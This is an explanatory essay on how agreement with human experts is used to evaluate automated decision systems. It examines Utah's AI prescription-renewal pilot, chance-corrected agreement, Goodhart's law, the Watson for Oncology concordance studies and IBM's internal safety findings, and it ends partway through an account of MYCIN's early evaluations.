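# When machines match human judgement but miss the purpose: agreement metrics, Goodhart's law and the goals of automation

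## What it means for a machine to match people, and what the match is for

People who build, buy or regulate automated systems often judge them by how closely they match people. A company that sells a diagnostic program may count how often it reaches the same answer as a doctor, and a school may compare an automated grader's marks with a teacher's. These measures are called agreement metrics. But people want the match because of some further benefit, such as profit, wider access to scarce knowledge or fewer injuries, and a system can score well on agreement without producing that benefit.

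A prescription service in Utah illustrates the difficulty. In January 2026 the state let the company Doctronic use an AI system to renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician had already written. The system asks the patient about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health, then recommends a renewal or refers the case to a doctor. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and the doctors who reviewed those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9% they wanted more information first, such as a lab result.

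A clinic that might buy the system wants to know how much of its doctors' time it would save. The 91% figure is only loosely related to that, because in the pilot's first phase a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request.

A patient wants to know whether the pill is still the right one. The reviewing doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI missed a new symptom, the doctor could agree with it and both would be wrong. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years, and asked the state to suspend the programme.

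The regulator has to decide when doctors can stop checking each case in advance. For that decision, the disagreements matter more than the agreements, because they show how much harm could follow if no doctor checked. They make up six or seven requests in every hundred. About three months into the pilot, officials reported on a status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". That is somewhat reassuring, though the company supplied the ratings. The state has still gone ahead with further pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, which Bruce (2026) lists in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

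### Agreement, and agreement with whom

A machine has behavioural equivalence with people when its outputs match theirs on the same inputs, to some stated degree. Testers usually state the degree as an agreement rate, the share of tested cases in which the machine gives the same answer as the human reference. The human reference is the person, panel or set of recorded decisions that the tester chose for comparison. Medical papers often call the agreement rate "concordance".

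How often a machine matches people depends on what counts as the same answer. Before the pilot, Doctronic's scientists compared its AI with clinicians on 500 urgent-care video consultations. The company's proposal, which forms part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), reports that the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, while the treatment plans aligned in 99.2%. The second rate is presumably higher because different diagnoses often lead to the same treatment, so a coarser comparison gives a higher score.

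The choice of inputs matters just as much. Those 500 consultations involved diagnosing new complaints, while the pilot involved renewing old prescriptions. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The 91% also covers only the cases in which the AI recommended a renewal. Doctors thought 69% of its escalations were appropriate and the rest overcautious, so they agreed with the system in about 85% of all cases (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69).

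### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement also flatters any machine that works on lopsided cases. Suppose experts look at 100 scans and say "no" to 95 of them. A machine that says "no" to everything, without looking, agrees with the experts 95% of the time. Statisticians deal with this by calculating kappa, which is agreement corrected for what chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

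Chance agreement is the expected rate of agreement if the machine and the experts kept their overall shares of "yes" and "no" but their answers were independent. For the machine that always outputs "no", it is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05, or 95%. Observed agreement is also 95%, so the numerator is zero and so is kappa. A perfect match would give a kappa of 1.

A second machine might say "yes" to six scans, three of which the experts also marked "yes". It misses two of the experts' five "yes" cases and adds three of its own, so it too agrees with them on 95 scans out of 100. But its chance agreement is 89.6%, which gives a kappa of about 0.52. The Utah figures give a kappa of about 0.61, if a doctor's request for more information counts as a vote against immediate renewal. The system and the doctors both favour renewal nearly three times in four, so they would agree in 61% of cases by chance.

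Kappa is still a single number, and it can mislead too. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, discourages companies from relying on overall agreement or kappa alone. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), it recommends reporting two figures instead: how often the new test is positive when the comparison method is positive, and how often it is negative when the comparison method is negative. The machine that always answers "no" scores 0% and 100%. The second machine scores 60% and about 97%, which shows that it falls short mainly on the positive cases.

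The FDA also raises a more basic problem, which no correction for chance can fix: "Two tests could agree and both be wrong." It therefore wants companies to compare a new test with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether the patient has the condition. It recommends reporting agreement only where no such standard exists and nobody can construct one. Agreement will be poor whether the new test is better or worse than the method it is compared with, and the FDA holds that statistics cannot determine which is true.

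### Why experts' agreement with each other serves as the ceiling

Experts often disagree, and when they do, no machine can match all of them. Testers therefore tend to treat the rate at which experts agree with each other as the most they can expect from a machine. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, applies this standard to Doctronic, reporting that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. The slides don't give either rate.

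A machine can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, so the ceiling set by human agreement is only a convention. Suppose two doctors agree on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A machine can match both of them on those 80, and on each of the other 20 it must match one of them, so its average agreement with the two can reach 90%. Its agreement with one doctor can be higher still if it copies that doctor's habits. A machine that reaches 80% could stand in for one of the doctors about as well as a colleague could. That is useful to know, but it doesn't establish how often the doctors are right.

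### Three goals

The reasons for wanting a match have not changed much in forty years. In the 1970s and 1980s programmers built "expert systems", programs that reasoned from rules of thumb taken from specialists. *Expert Systems*, Buchanan's paper on their possible use in NASA's space station, reproduces a 1984 survey of 86 users of the tools for building such programs. The users named five benefits: replicating expertise, preserving it, raising productivity and cutting costs, freeing human experts for harder problems, and giving inexperienced staff an expert to consult.

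Two of these, productivity and freeing up experts, are about money or time. The other three are about spreading knowledge, or keeping it when an expert retires. Buchanan assumes that expertise is scarce and "never close enough to those who need it in a hurry". One of his examples is a rural doctor who rarely sees an unusual disease and would benefit from some of what a university specialist knows.

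The list omits safety, the third goal that people now attach to automation. Sometimes safety is the main aim, as when people hope that self-driving cars will cause fewer injuries. In Utah it is closer to a constraint, because the state hopes to lighten clinicians' workload, keep patients on their medicines and widen access while maintaining the same standard of safety as before.

An agreement rate doesn't measure any of these goals directly, and it bears on each of them differently. Doctronic's benchmarks for the first phase were the share of renewals the AI approved, its concordance with doctors, and whether the prescription reached the pharmacy. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that it did not yet have "robust evidence on benefits", since it had left most outcome measures to later phases. An outcome is what happens in the world once people use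 the system, such as survival, crashes or earnings. Checking safety first is sensible, but it meant that the early figures measured whether the AI resembled a doctor and gave little evidence of whether anyone was better off.

### Better or cheaper

Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, distinguish two reasons for delegating a task to somebody or something else, which helps to work out when agreement is enough. Their case is Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments. Strategic delegation means handing over a task because the delegate will do it better, which is why people call a plumber. Economic delegation means handing it over to save resources, even if the work is no better, which is why many people pay a cleaner.

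If the reason for delegating is cost, the machine only has to perform about as well as the experts it relieves, and a high agreement rate is good evidence that it does. The argument also depends on delegation saving resources, which Di Nucci and his co-authors state as an assumption. Agreement is no evidence for that, because a clinic could buy a system that matches its doctors perfectly and then pay the same doctors to check every answer.

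If the purpose of automation is to improve quality, agreement with experts is the wrong test, because it can show at most that the machine is no worse than they are. A machine that improves on the experts must sometimes disagree with them, and someone then has to find out who was right, using a standard independent of both. For a diagnosis, a later test sometimes provides that standard. For the choice of a cancer treatment, there is often no standard as firm, because the relevant trials do not exist or do not settle the individual case.

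Di Nucci and colleagues argue that only the quality reason could justify letting a machine make the decision, since patients want the best recommendation, not the cheapest. This seems too strict when the alternative is no doctor. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. A patient there who would otherwise run out of medicine benefits from a machine that is only as good as a doctor.

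However, when a system is meant to spread knowledge, it is harder to choose which people to compare it with. As the same chapter points out, a hospital that brings in a system because it lacks specialists learns little by comparing it with its own staff, whose judgement it hoped to improve on. The hospital would have to compare the system with the distant specialists, and even then its patients, drugs and budget may differ from theirs.

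### Goodhart's law, and two different gaps

An agreement rate is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for a goal. The British economist Charles Goodhart gave the best-known warning about proxies in a 1975 article on monetary policy, where he wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people try to use it to control something. For example, a central bank might notice that the money supply and prices have long moved together, and start controlling the money supply to hold prices down. Banks and borrowers then change their behaviour, and the old relationship stops holding.

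The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern drew on an earlier formulation by Keith Hoskin and had examinations in mind. The more everyone expects good results, the less a good result helps to tell one student from another. Researchers have since described four mechanisms that can break the link between a measure and what it is meant to track.

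Both wordings presuppose that the measure was good to begin with. Often it was not, and people who use Goodhart's law to explain every disappointing metric confuse measures that were always poor with measures that became poor once they were made targets.

In one case, the measure never tracked the goal. A machine that always says "no" misses every sick patient, even if nobody games the measure. In Utah, as long as a practitioner must authorise every renewal, agreement could rise from 91% to 99% without saving anyone time.

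In the other, the measure tracked the goal until somebody made the measure a target. Suppose Utah promised to lift the advance checks once doctors agreed with 97% of the recommended renewals. Doctronic could reach that figure by improving the system's judgement, or by having the system escalate every case with a hint of doubt, which would leave only the easy renewals in the count. Escalating more would raise agreement, but it would also increase doctors' workload and patients' waiting times. Doctors already consider 31% of the escalations overcautious, so there is some room to escalate more.

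A tester can catch the first problem before launch by checking whether systems with higher agreement deliver more of what people want. A measure with the second problem passes that check but goes wrong later, so the tester has to repeat the check for as long as anyone has a reason to aim for a high score.

There are four overlapping views of the gap between matching people's judgement and getting the intended benefit. Some hold that agreement with good experts is a sound test, and often the best one available. Others hold that only outcomes are an adequate test, because experts can be wrong and a machine that agrees with them can be wrong too. A third group accepts that agreement can be informative, but expects it to become unreliable once developers select or train systems to score well on it. The fourth view is that the benefit depends mostly on how people use the system, so even a perfect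 match may save no money, teach nobody anything and prevent no injuries.

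## Watson for Oncology: agreement with cancer specialists and what followed

IBM began selling Watson for Oncology, its program for recommending cancer treatments, in about 2014. The company wanted a large new business in health care. Its executives also spoke of democratising medical knowledge so that patients would get the best care wherever they lived and whatever they earned. But most of the published research on the program reported only how often its recommendations matched those of cancer doctors.

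### How the program worked

A nurse or doctor entered a patient's details, such as age, cancer stage and earlier treatments. The program then listed possible treatments, marked green for "recommended", orange for "for consideration" or red for "not recommended". It also supplied supporting journal articles.

*IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by reporters from the medical news site STAT, published in Scientific American, reported that Watson's recommendations came entirely from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK), a leading cancer hospital in New York, and not from those articles. The reporters watched three of these doctors work through bladder cancer cases with five IBM engineers, deciding which treatments Watson should recommend for each kind of patient. The doctors relied on good trials where they existed and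 on their own experience elsewhere. Watson's training did not include how long past patients had survived.

Watson for Oncology therefore resembled the expert systems of the 1980s, with a single hospital as its expert. Doctors elsewhere who measured their agreement with it were mostly measuring how closely their practice resembled MSK's. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019) found a possible sign of this at a cancer centre in New Jersey. One of the breast cancer specialists they tested had previously worked at MSK, and she chose a "recommended" treatment in 84% of cases, compared with 75% for her colleagues. The difference could be due to chance, because the study tested only three doctors.

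MSK's doctors were open about their influence on Watson. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called it "a very unapologetic bias" and said that doctors who rarely see a particular cancer should be able to draw on the hospital's experience. IBM made much the same promise to hospitals with few specialists. Some of its claims went further, such as a sales representative's statement that the program could identify "even new approaches" to treatment. That was implausible for a system built from one hospital's existing preferences.

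### The Manipal study

The best-known test was at the Manipal Comprehensive Cancer Centre in Bangalore, India. Between 2014 and 2016 the hospital's tumour board, a group of specialists who decide on treatment together, made recommendations for 638 breast cancers. Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues ran the same cases through Watson in 2016 and described the test in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2018). They counted a match whenever the board's treatment was among Watson's "recommended" or "for consideration" options.

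By that count, Watson matched 73% of the board's original decisions, according to IBM's blog post *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*. After the board looked again at the cases that did not match, the rate rose to 90%, the figure Manipal's doctors presented at a conference in December 2016. In the journal paper, the final rate is 93%.

The broad definition of a match accounts for a good part of that figure. The review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board's choice was "recommended" in 62% of cases and "for consideration" in another 31%. Counting both is fair if a hospital wants to know whether Watson would steer its doctors away from treatments that experts favour. It is too generous if doctors will take Watson's first choice, as they might in a hospital with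 no oncologist. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) found a similar gap in seven studies with 1,738 patients, where agreement was 84% on the broad definition and 55% on the narrow one.

The board had good reason to review the cases a second time. Watson was using the drugs and guidelines of 2016, while some of the board's decisions dated from 2014, so part of the original disagreement was due to the difference in dates. The second review was also blinded. IBM took the rise in agreement as a sign that Watson's recommendations had kept pace with the science.

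However, the board reviewed only the cases that disagreed, so the agreement rate could not fall. It could have risen even if medical knowledge had not changed. If the board's choice in any case simply varied from one meeting to the next, matching one of Watson's options 73% of the time, a second review of the 27% of cases that disagreed would bring 73% of them into agreement. That is about 20% of all cases, so agreement would rise to 93%. The assumption is extreme, since many cases have an obvious answer and new drugs surely explain some of the changes. But reviewing only the disagreements cannot separate the two explanations. To do that, the board would also have had to review a sample of the cases that agreed and count how many no longer did.

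The doctors changed their answers, and the study counted the resulting agreement in Watson's favour. The 73% figure compares Watson with the doctors' original treatment decisions, while the 93% figure compares it partly with revised answers that came too late to affect those decisions. A hospital thinking of buying Watson in 2016 would reasonably care more about current practice than about practice in 2014, but it would need an estimate that could fall as well as rise when doctors revised their answers.

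The average also hides large differences between patients. Fierce Biotech's *Study*, a report on the conference presentation, gives agreement of 80% for cancers that had not spread, 45% for cancers that had (metastatic cancers), and 35% for tumours it describes as HER2-negative, meaning they do not overproduce a protein that some drugs target. These figures appear next to the headline figure of 90%, but they cannot be a breakdown of it, because every cancer has either spread or not and agreement was no higher than 80% in either group. They are consistent with the original 73%. Somashekhar and colleagues also found less agreement for most groups of older patients. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, adds that the study left out some breast cancers and that people at the hospital extracted the data in the form Watson needed.

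### Lower agreement in other hospitals

In 2017 oncologists at Copenhagen's Rigshospitalet, Denmark's leading hospital, tried Watson on 31 virtual patients. About a third of its recommendations matched their own practice, another third were acceptable but differed in part, and the doctors considered the remaining third seriously flawed. The hospital dropped the project. Leif Jensen, who directed the centre that includes the oncology department, told STAT that Watson gave too much weight to American studies and too little to European and international ones.

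With a sample of only 31, the Danish rate of 33% is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about a fifth and a half. The Danish doctors also counted more strictly than those at Manipal. If they had included partial matches, their rate would have been about two-thirds, not far below Manipal's 73% before the second review. The categories are not identical, but much of the difference between 33% and 93% may come from how each group counted matches.

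South Korean hospitals reported middling agreement rates that depended heavily on how agreement was defined. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) covered 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer at Gil Medical Center in Incheon, and *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) covered 69 patients with bowel cancer at the same hospital. In both groups, Watson listed the doctors' treatment as "recommended" less than half the time, but also counting treatments listed as "for consideration" raised agreement to nearly 90%.

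Another Korean study, of 656 patients with bowel cancer, shows that agreement can drop sharply even when the program stays the same. According to Wu and colleagues, doctors in South Korea started prescribing biologic drugs for metastatic disease after insurance began to cover them. Watson kept putting older chemotherapy first, and agreement on those cases fell from 64.2% to 20.3%.

A single missing treatment sometimes accounted for much of the disagreement. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared Watson with specialists in Qingdao, China, on 235 patients with stomach cancer and found 54.5% agreement. Fifty-five of the patients had received S-1 with oxaliplatin, a drug combination that Chinese doctors commonly use but Watson did not offer. If Watson had listed it, agreement would have been 77.9%.

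| Place | Patients | "Recommended" only | With "for consideration" | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangalore, India | 638, breast | 62% | 93% | Somashekhar and colleagues |
| New Jersey, US | 88, breast | 78.5% | 87.9% | McNamara and colleagues |
| Incheon, South Korea | 65, stomach | 41.5% | 87.7% | Choi and colleagues |
| Incheon, South Korea | 69, bowel | 46.4% | 87% | Kim and colleagues |
| South Korea | 656, bowel | 48.9% | 65.8% | Wu and colleagues |
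| Qingdao, China | 235, stomach | 43.0% | 54.5% | Tian and colleagues |

Wu and colleagues report that Watson's agreement with cancer specialists ranged across 26 studies from 23.2%, for 95 Korean patients with breast cancer, to 95.83%, for 24 Chinese patients with ovarian cancer. But their table also shows that the same Chinese study found only 5 matches out of 42 for stomach cancer, or about 12%, which is below the range they give. Because the rates vary so much, it makes little sense to quote one for Watson without naming the cancer, the hospital and the year.

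### IBM's defence of agreement studies

IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson*, a 2017 blog post, sets out the company's case for these studies. It was written by Andrew Norden, an oncologist who was deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division and a co-author of the Manipal paper. Norden compared Watson to a colleague who gives a second opinion. Cancer doctors often consult each other, he wrote, and several different opinions can all be reasonable. A matching opinion gives the doctor more confidence in the plan, while a different one may lead the doctor to look at the evidence again and change the plan. He acknowledged that agreement fell to 49% for some stomach cancers in South Korea, which he attributed to local guidelines and drug availability, but he held that Watson's options could still be valuable there.

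He similarly defended the low agreement rate for metastatic breast cancer at Manipal. "Watson wasn't wrong", he wrote, because the doctors had often overridden a well-founded recommendation to suit the patient's circumstances. One of his own patients wanted a treatment that would not make her hair fall out before her daughter's wedding.

Agreement with specialists is a reasonable first check, because nobody would want a second opinion from a program that contradicted good specialists on most routine cases. Somashekhar also saw a practical use for Watson. Manipal's board could discuss only about one case in six, and patients might benefit if Watson could give something close to the board's answer in the other five. Agreement with the board is a good measure of whether Watson could do this, provided that the undiscussed cases resemble the ones in the study.

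The second-opinion argument is weak because, if agreement reassures doctors and disagreement gives them ideas, no agreement rate could count against the product. Watson's value then depends on whether doctors change their decisions for the better when it disagrees with them, which a concordance study does not measure. MRDM, a Dutch company that was helping IBM to introduce Watson in the Netherlands, told STAT that it had no interest in concordance and wanted to know "whether the system will challenge us in our thinking".

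Norden also rejected the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling the program, arguing that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes. But a parachute's benefit is enormous and visible within minutes, while two defensible cancer treatments may differ by a few months of survival, which doctors can't detect without a careful comparison.

### Did patients live longer?

A few researchers did look at survival. Tian and colleagues followed their patients in Qingdao, and those whose treatment matched one of Watson's options lived 30.0 months on average, compared with 16.4 months for the rest. After they adjusted for cancer stage and two other features of the tumour, the matching group's risk of death at any given time was still about 63% lower.

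The doctors chose these treatments without Watson, and two senior physicians entered the cases afterwards, so the comparison is not evidence that using Watson helps. At most, it suggests that the treatments on Watson's list were better than the ones off it, and even that is doubtful. Of the 107 patients in the non-matching group, 55 had received S-1 with oxaliplatin, which Tian and colleagues consider similarly effective to the standard alternatives. If they are right, about half the group lost nothing by having a treatment that Watson did not offer, and it is hard to explain such a large survival gap by the choice of treatment. Some of the others were probably sicker to begin with. Six, for example, took apatinib, which doctors use for metastatic stomach cancer after two earlier lines of treatment. Among patients with stage IV disease, the most advanced, the difference in survival was not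 statistically significant.

Two studies of bowel cancer linked treatment that matched Watson's advice to longer survival, but neither shows that Watson prolonged patients' lives. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* covered 250 patients in Shanghai and found 91% agreement. Wu and colleagues warn that in the other study, of 175 patients, advanced disease was associated with both lower agreement and earlier death, so the stage of the cancer may explain the link. To learn whether Watson prolongs life, researchers would have to give it to some doctors and not others, then follow their patients.

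### Safety: the internal documents

In July 2018 journalists obtained parts of two slide presentations that Norden had given inside IBM in June and July 2017, around the time of his blog post on concordance. According to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), the slides reported that IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although bevacizumab's label warns against giving it to patients with serious bleeding because it can cause a fatal haemorrhage.

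Norden blamed the training. One or two doctors had taught the program what to recommend for each type of cancer, using "synthetic" cases, meaning patients the doctors had made up. There were 635 cases for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about the numbers. IBM executives had said publicly that Watson learned from the records of real patients.

The slides also described the agreement studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". Both the broad definition of a match and the practice of re-examining only the disagreements would fit that description.

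MSK replied that, as far as it knew, the bevacizumab recommendation was part of IBM's testing and never reached a real patient. It defended synthetic cases by saying that standards of care change too quickly for old records to reflect them, and stressed that the treating doctor always had to make the decision. IBM answered that it had released 11 updates in the previous year, which added national guidelines for several cancers. Morris (2018) wrote in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* that no patients were harmed, but STAT reported only that the documents do not mention any harm.

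MSK's point about testing is fair, because tests are meant to catch such errors before they reach anyone, but the slides also include complaints from hospitals already using the product. The agreement studies were a poor way to find errors like this one, because they counted a dangerous recommendation and a harmless difference of opinion as one disagreement each.

A later study in Bangkok came closer to measuring safety. In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (2021), Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, some of them IBM staff, examined 313 pairs of treatments, each with one from Watson and one from the patient's own doctors at Bumrungrad International Hospital. Where the two differed, a panel of the hospital's oncologists judged both without knowing which was which. The panel found only Watson's treatment unacceptable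 in 47 pairs, only the doctors' in 19, and both in 28, so Watson's treatment was unacceptable in 24% of all pairs and the doctors' in 15%. In one lung cancer case, the panel rejected Watson's bevacizumab partly because of the risk of bleeding.

The comparison probably favoured the doctors, since "acceptable" meant that a treatment followed the hospital's own practice. But the study left out recommendations unavailable in Thailand, which helped Watson. The panel also did not examine the 166 pairs with identical treatments, so it could not have noticed a mistake that Watson and the doctors shared.

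### Hospitals without specialists

The best evidence that Watson could spread knowledge comes from the New Jersey study. McNamara and colleagues, several of whom worked for IBM or its partner Cota, showed breast cancer cases to three breast specialists and ten oncologists who mainly treated other cancers. The doctors chose a treatment, then saw Watson's options along with Cota's data on how similar patients had fared, and chose again. The non-specialists' share of acceptable choices rose from 75.5% to 95.3%, while the specialists' share changed little, from 89.7% to 88.5%.

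However, a treatment counted as "acceptable" if Watson classed it as either "recommended" or "for consideration". After seeing Watson's list, the non-specialists moved towards it and ended up closer to it than the specialists were. This shows that they were willing to follow Watson, but not that their patients would have done better. The specialists' disagreements with Watson were mostly in seven of the 88 cases, and seeing its options did not change their minds. In one of these cases, Watson suggested chemotherapy for a 77-year-old woman for whom two specialists preferred hormone treatment. A non-specialist who followed Watson in cases like that would have moved away from the experts. In the other cases, the shift probably brought the non-specialists closer to specialist practice, which counts in Watson's favour.

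These were trained oncologists at a large American cancer centre, but IBM's promise mattered most in places like UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia's capital, which had no oncologists. Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme at Bumrungrad, told Scientific American that doctors at UB Songdo followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Chen considered this "incredibly beneficial", and it may well have been, because the alternative was treatment by generalists with little or no cancer training. But Chen's company was the majority owner of UB Songdo, and a high rate of compliance doesn't show how the patients fared. A bad recommendation would also be hardest to catch in a hospital without oncologists.

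Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, gave an example of what a generalist might miss. Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for his patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, but the supporting study it showed him was of patients whose cancer had reached them. Kang noticed the mismatch because he knew the field, and Watson could not explain the recommendation.

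IBM's supporters often cited studies from well-staffed hospitals as evidence for using Watson in poorly staffed ones. Somashekhar and colleagues concluded that Watson might help "especially at centers where expert breast cancer resources are limited", though they had tested it in a hospital with a full tumour board. Coiera objected that the Manipal data could not support such a conclusion, because they did not show how Watson affected doctors' decisions or how those decisions affected patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Can AI improve cancer care in remote areas?* mentions a study from Mexico City whose researchers thought the program would be "particularly beneficial" for remote clinics, but the study was qualitative and did not compare patients' results.

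In a Chinese study of 246 patients with cervical cancer, which Wu and colleagues include in their review, the odds that Watson's recommendations matched the actual treatment were about a third lower for patients registered in rural areas. IBM most hoped to reach this kind of patient. The match was worse perhaps because these patients could not get or afford what Watson recommended.

### Sales, withdrawal and the end of Watson Health

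Agreement rates affected sales. The Copenhagen hospital declined to buy Watson after finding 33% agreement, while IBM advertised the high rates from India and Thailand. In September 2017, just over 50 hospitals had contracts for the program, only two of them in the United States. By mid-2018, IBM reported 230 hospitals and more than 84,000 patients, though those totals included its genomics products.

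The income was modest by IBM's standards. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. If they had paid those fees for all 84,000 patients, the total would have been between $17 million and $84 million. IBM had recently spent $2.6 billion on Truven, a health data company, and employed 7,000 people in Watson Health.

Buyers had trouble finding a use for a program that matched their own doctors. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details. On the day STAT's reporters visited, Watson recommended chemotherapy that the oncologists had already chosen. According to the internal slides, one of the hospital's doctors told IBM, "We bought it for marketing," and said the hospital could not use it for most cases. In Bangkok, Chen's colleagues saw little point in adding local treatments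 to Watson only to have it recommend those treatments back to them. IBM had lost a customer in Denmark because agreement was low, but in a hospital with good specialists, a program that agreed with them could do little more than save time and reassure people.

IBM could have measured the savings, as it did for another Watson product that matched patients to clinical trials. That product cut the time for screening a group of 90 patients from 110 minutes to 24. Norden warned in his slides that sophisticated customers of Watson for Oncology would want solid evidence of lower costs, better quality and compliance with guidelines, and that the system as it stood was unlikely to improve any of them. He advised against a rigorous study at that point because the result could be "embarrassing at best" and might seriously damage the business.

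IBM later withdrew Watson for Oncology, and in January 2022 it agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Watson Health had many other products and several expensive acquisitions to pay for, so the sale is only weak evidence about the cancer program.

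## The case for agreement with experts as a test

Much of the trouble with Watson's agreement rates came from how IBM and its customers measured them. They counted matches generously and, in most of the studies, did not score any human doctors on the same scale. A better test can avoid both faults. Defenders of such tests argue that for many tasks there is nothing better than expert judgement to compare a machine with, at least before it is in use, though they rarely claim that experts are always right.

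### When nobody has the answer

The developers of MYCIN gave the fullest early version of this argument. MYCIN was a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It asked about the patient and applied about 450 if-then rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of the developers' 1984 book on the project, describes two standards for judging such a program. One is what eventually turns out to be right, and the other is what a human expert recommends when given the same information.

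Doctors have to start treating meningitis or a blood infection before the laboratory has identified the cause, which makes the first standard a problem even though it sounds better. Suppose MYCIN recommends drugs that cover the four most likely bacteria, and the laboratory then finds a fifth, so rare that no specialist had considered it. The developers doubted that this would make the advice wrong. Patients' outcomes are also an unreliable guide, because some patients die despite the best treatment and others recover despite poor treatment. The developers therefore counted MYCIN's advice as right whenever it matched the experts', even if both later proved wrong.

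Testing advice by whether experts agree with it has some merit, because it means judging a decision by what anyone could have known at the time. Outcomes depend partly on luck, which evens out over many patients, so a large enough trial could still show which advice was better, but it would often have to be very large. If 20% of patients died under one policy and 25% under another, researchers would need about 1,100 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas MYCIN's developers had trouble getting specialists to review 15 cases.

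Outcomes can also mislead because the experts helped to cause them. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, give the example of a bank whose expert predicts that a company will be in poor shape within a year. The bank withdraws its support, and a year later the company is in poor shape, perhaps because of the withdrawal. A program that made the same prediction would look accurate, and one that recommended continued support would look wrong, even though the bank never tried its advice.

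Hripcsak and Wilcox (2002), in *Reference standards, judges, and comparison subjects*, note that in medical computing the right response is sometimes unknown, and sometimes no simple right response exists. Experts can then supply their own answers, judge the machine's answers, or take the same test as the machine. Watson's testers mostly had doctors supply answers. MYCIN's developers first asked experts to judge its answers, and later had other doctors take the test as well, which changed what the developers thought of their results.

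### The first two evaluations of MYCIN

In the first study, which Edward Shortliffe reported in his 1974 dissertation, five specialists from Stanford's infectious disease division reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood. Each ran one case through the program and read printouts of the other 14. They approved of just under 75% of the advice.

The developers found this figure hard to interpret. It seemed low for an expert program, but they did not know what a human specialist would have scored. The evaluators knew they were marking a computer, and seemed to hold it to a stricter standard than they would a colleague. They all came from the institution that had built MYCIN, so they might have shared its prescribing habits.

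The second study dealt with the last of these problems. Ten evaluators, five of them from outside Stanford, received the charts of 15 patients up to the point when someone had to choose a treatment. The developers had refined the program considerably since the first study, but approval was again about 75%. The evaluators still knew the advice came from a computer. One doubted that a computer could tell how ill a patient was, and thought a doctor would have to see the patient to judge.

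The experience also showed that testing against experts can be slow. Some evaluators took more than a year to return their forms, even though the developers paid them a small fee. Such testing is still quicker and cheaper than a clinical trial, and a team can do it on old records without exposing patients to the program.

### The blinded study

The third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), established MYCIN's reputation. It used ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital, chosen by a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods. Five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed for all ten patients from the same written summaries that MYCIN used. The researchers also included the treatment the patients had actually received, so there were nine human prescribers in all,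 plus MYCIN.

Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and did not know that a computer had written any of them. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
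|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 of 10 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
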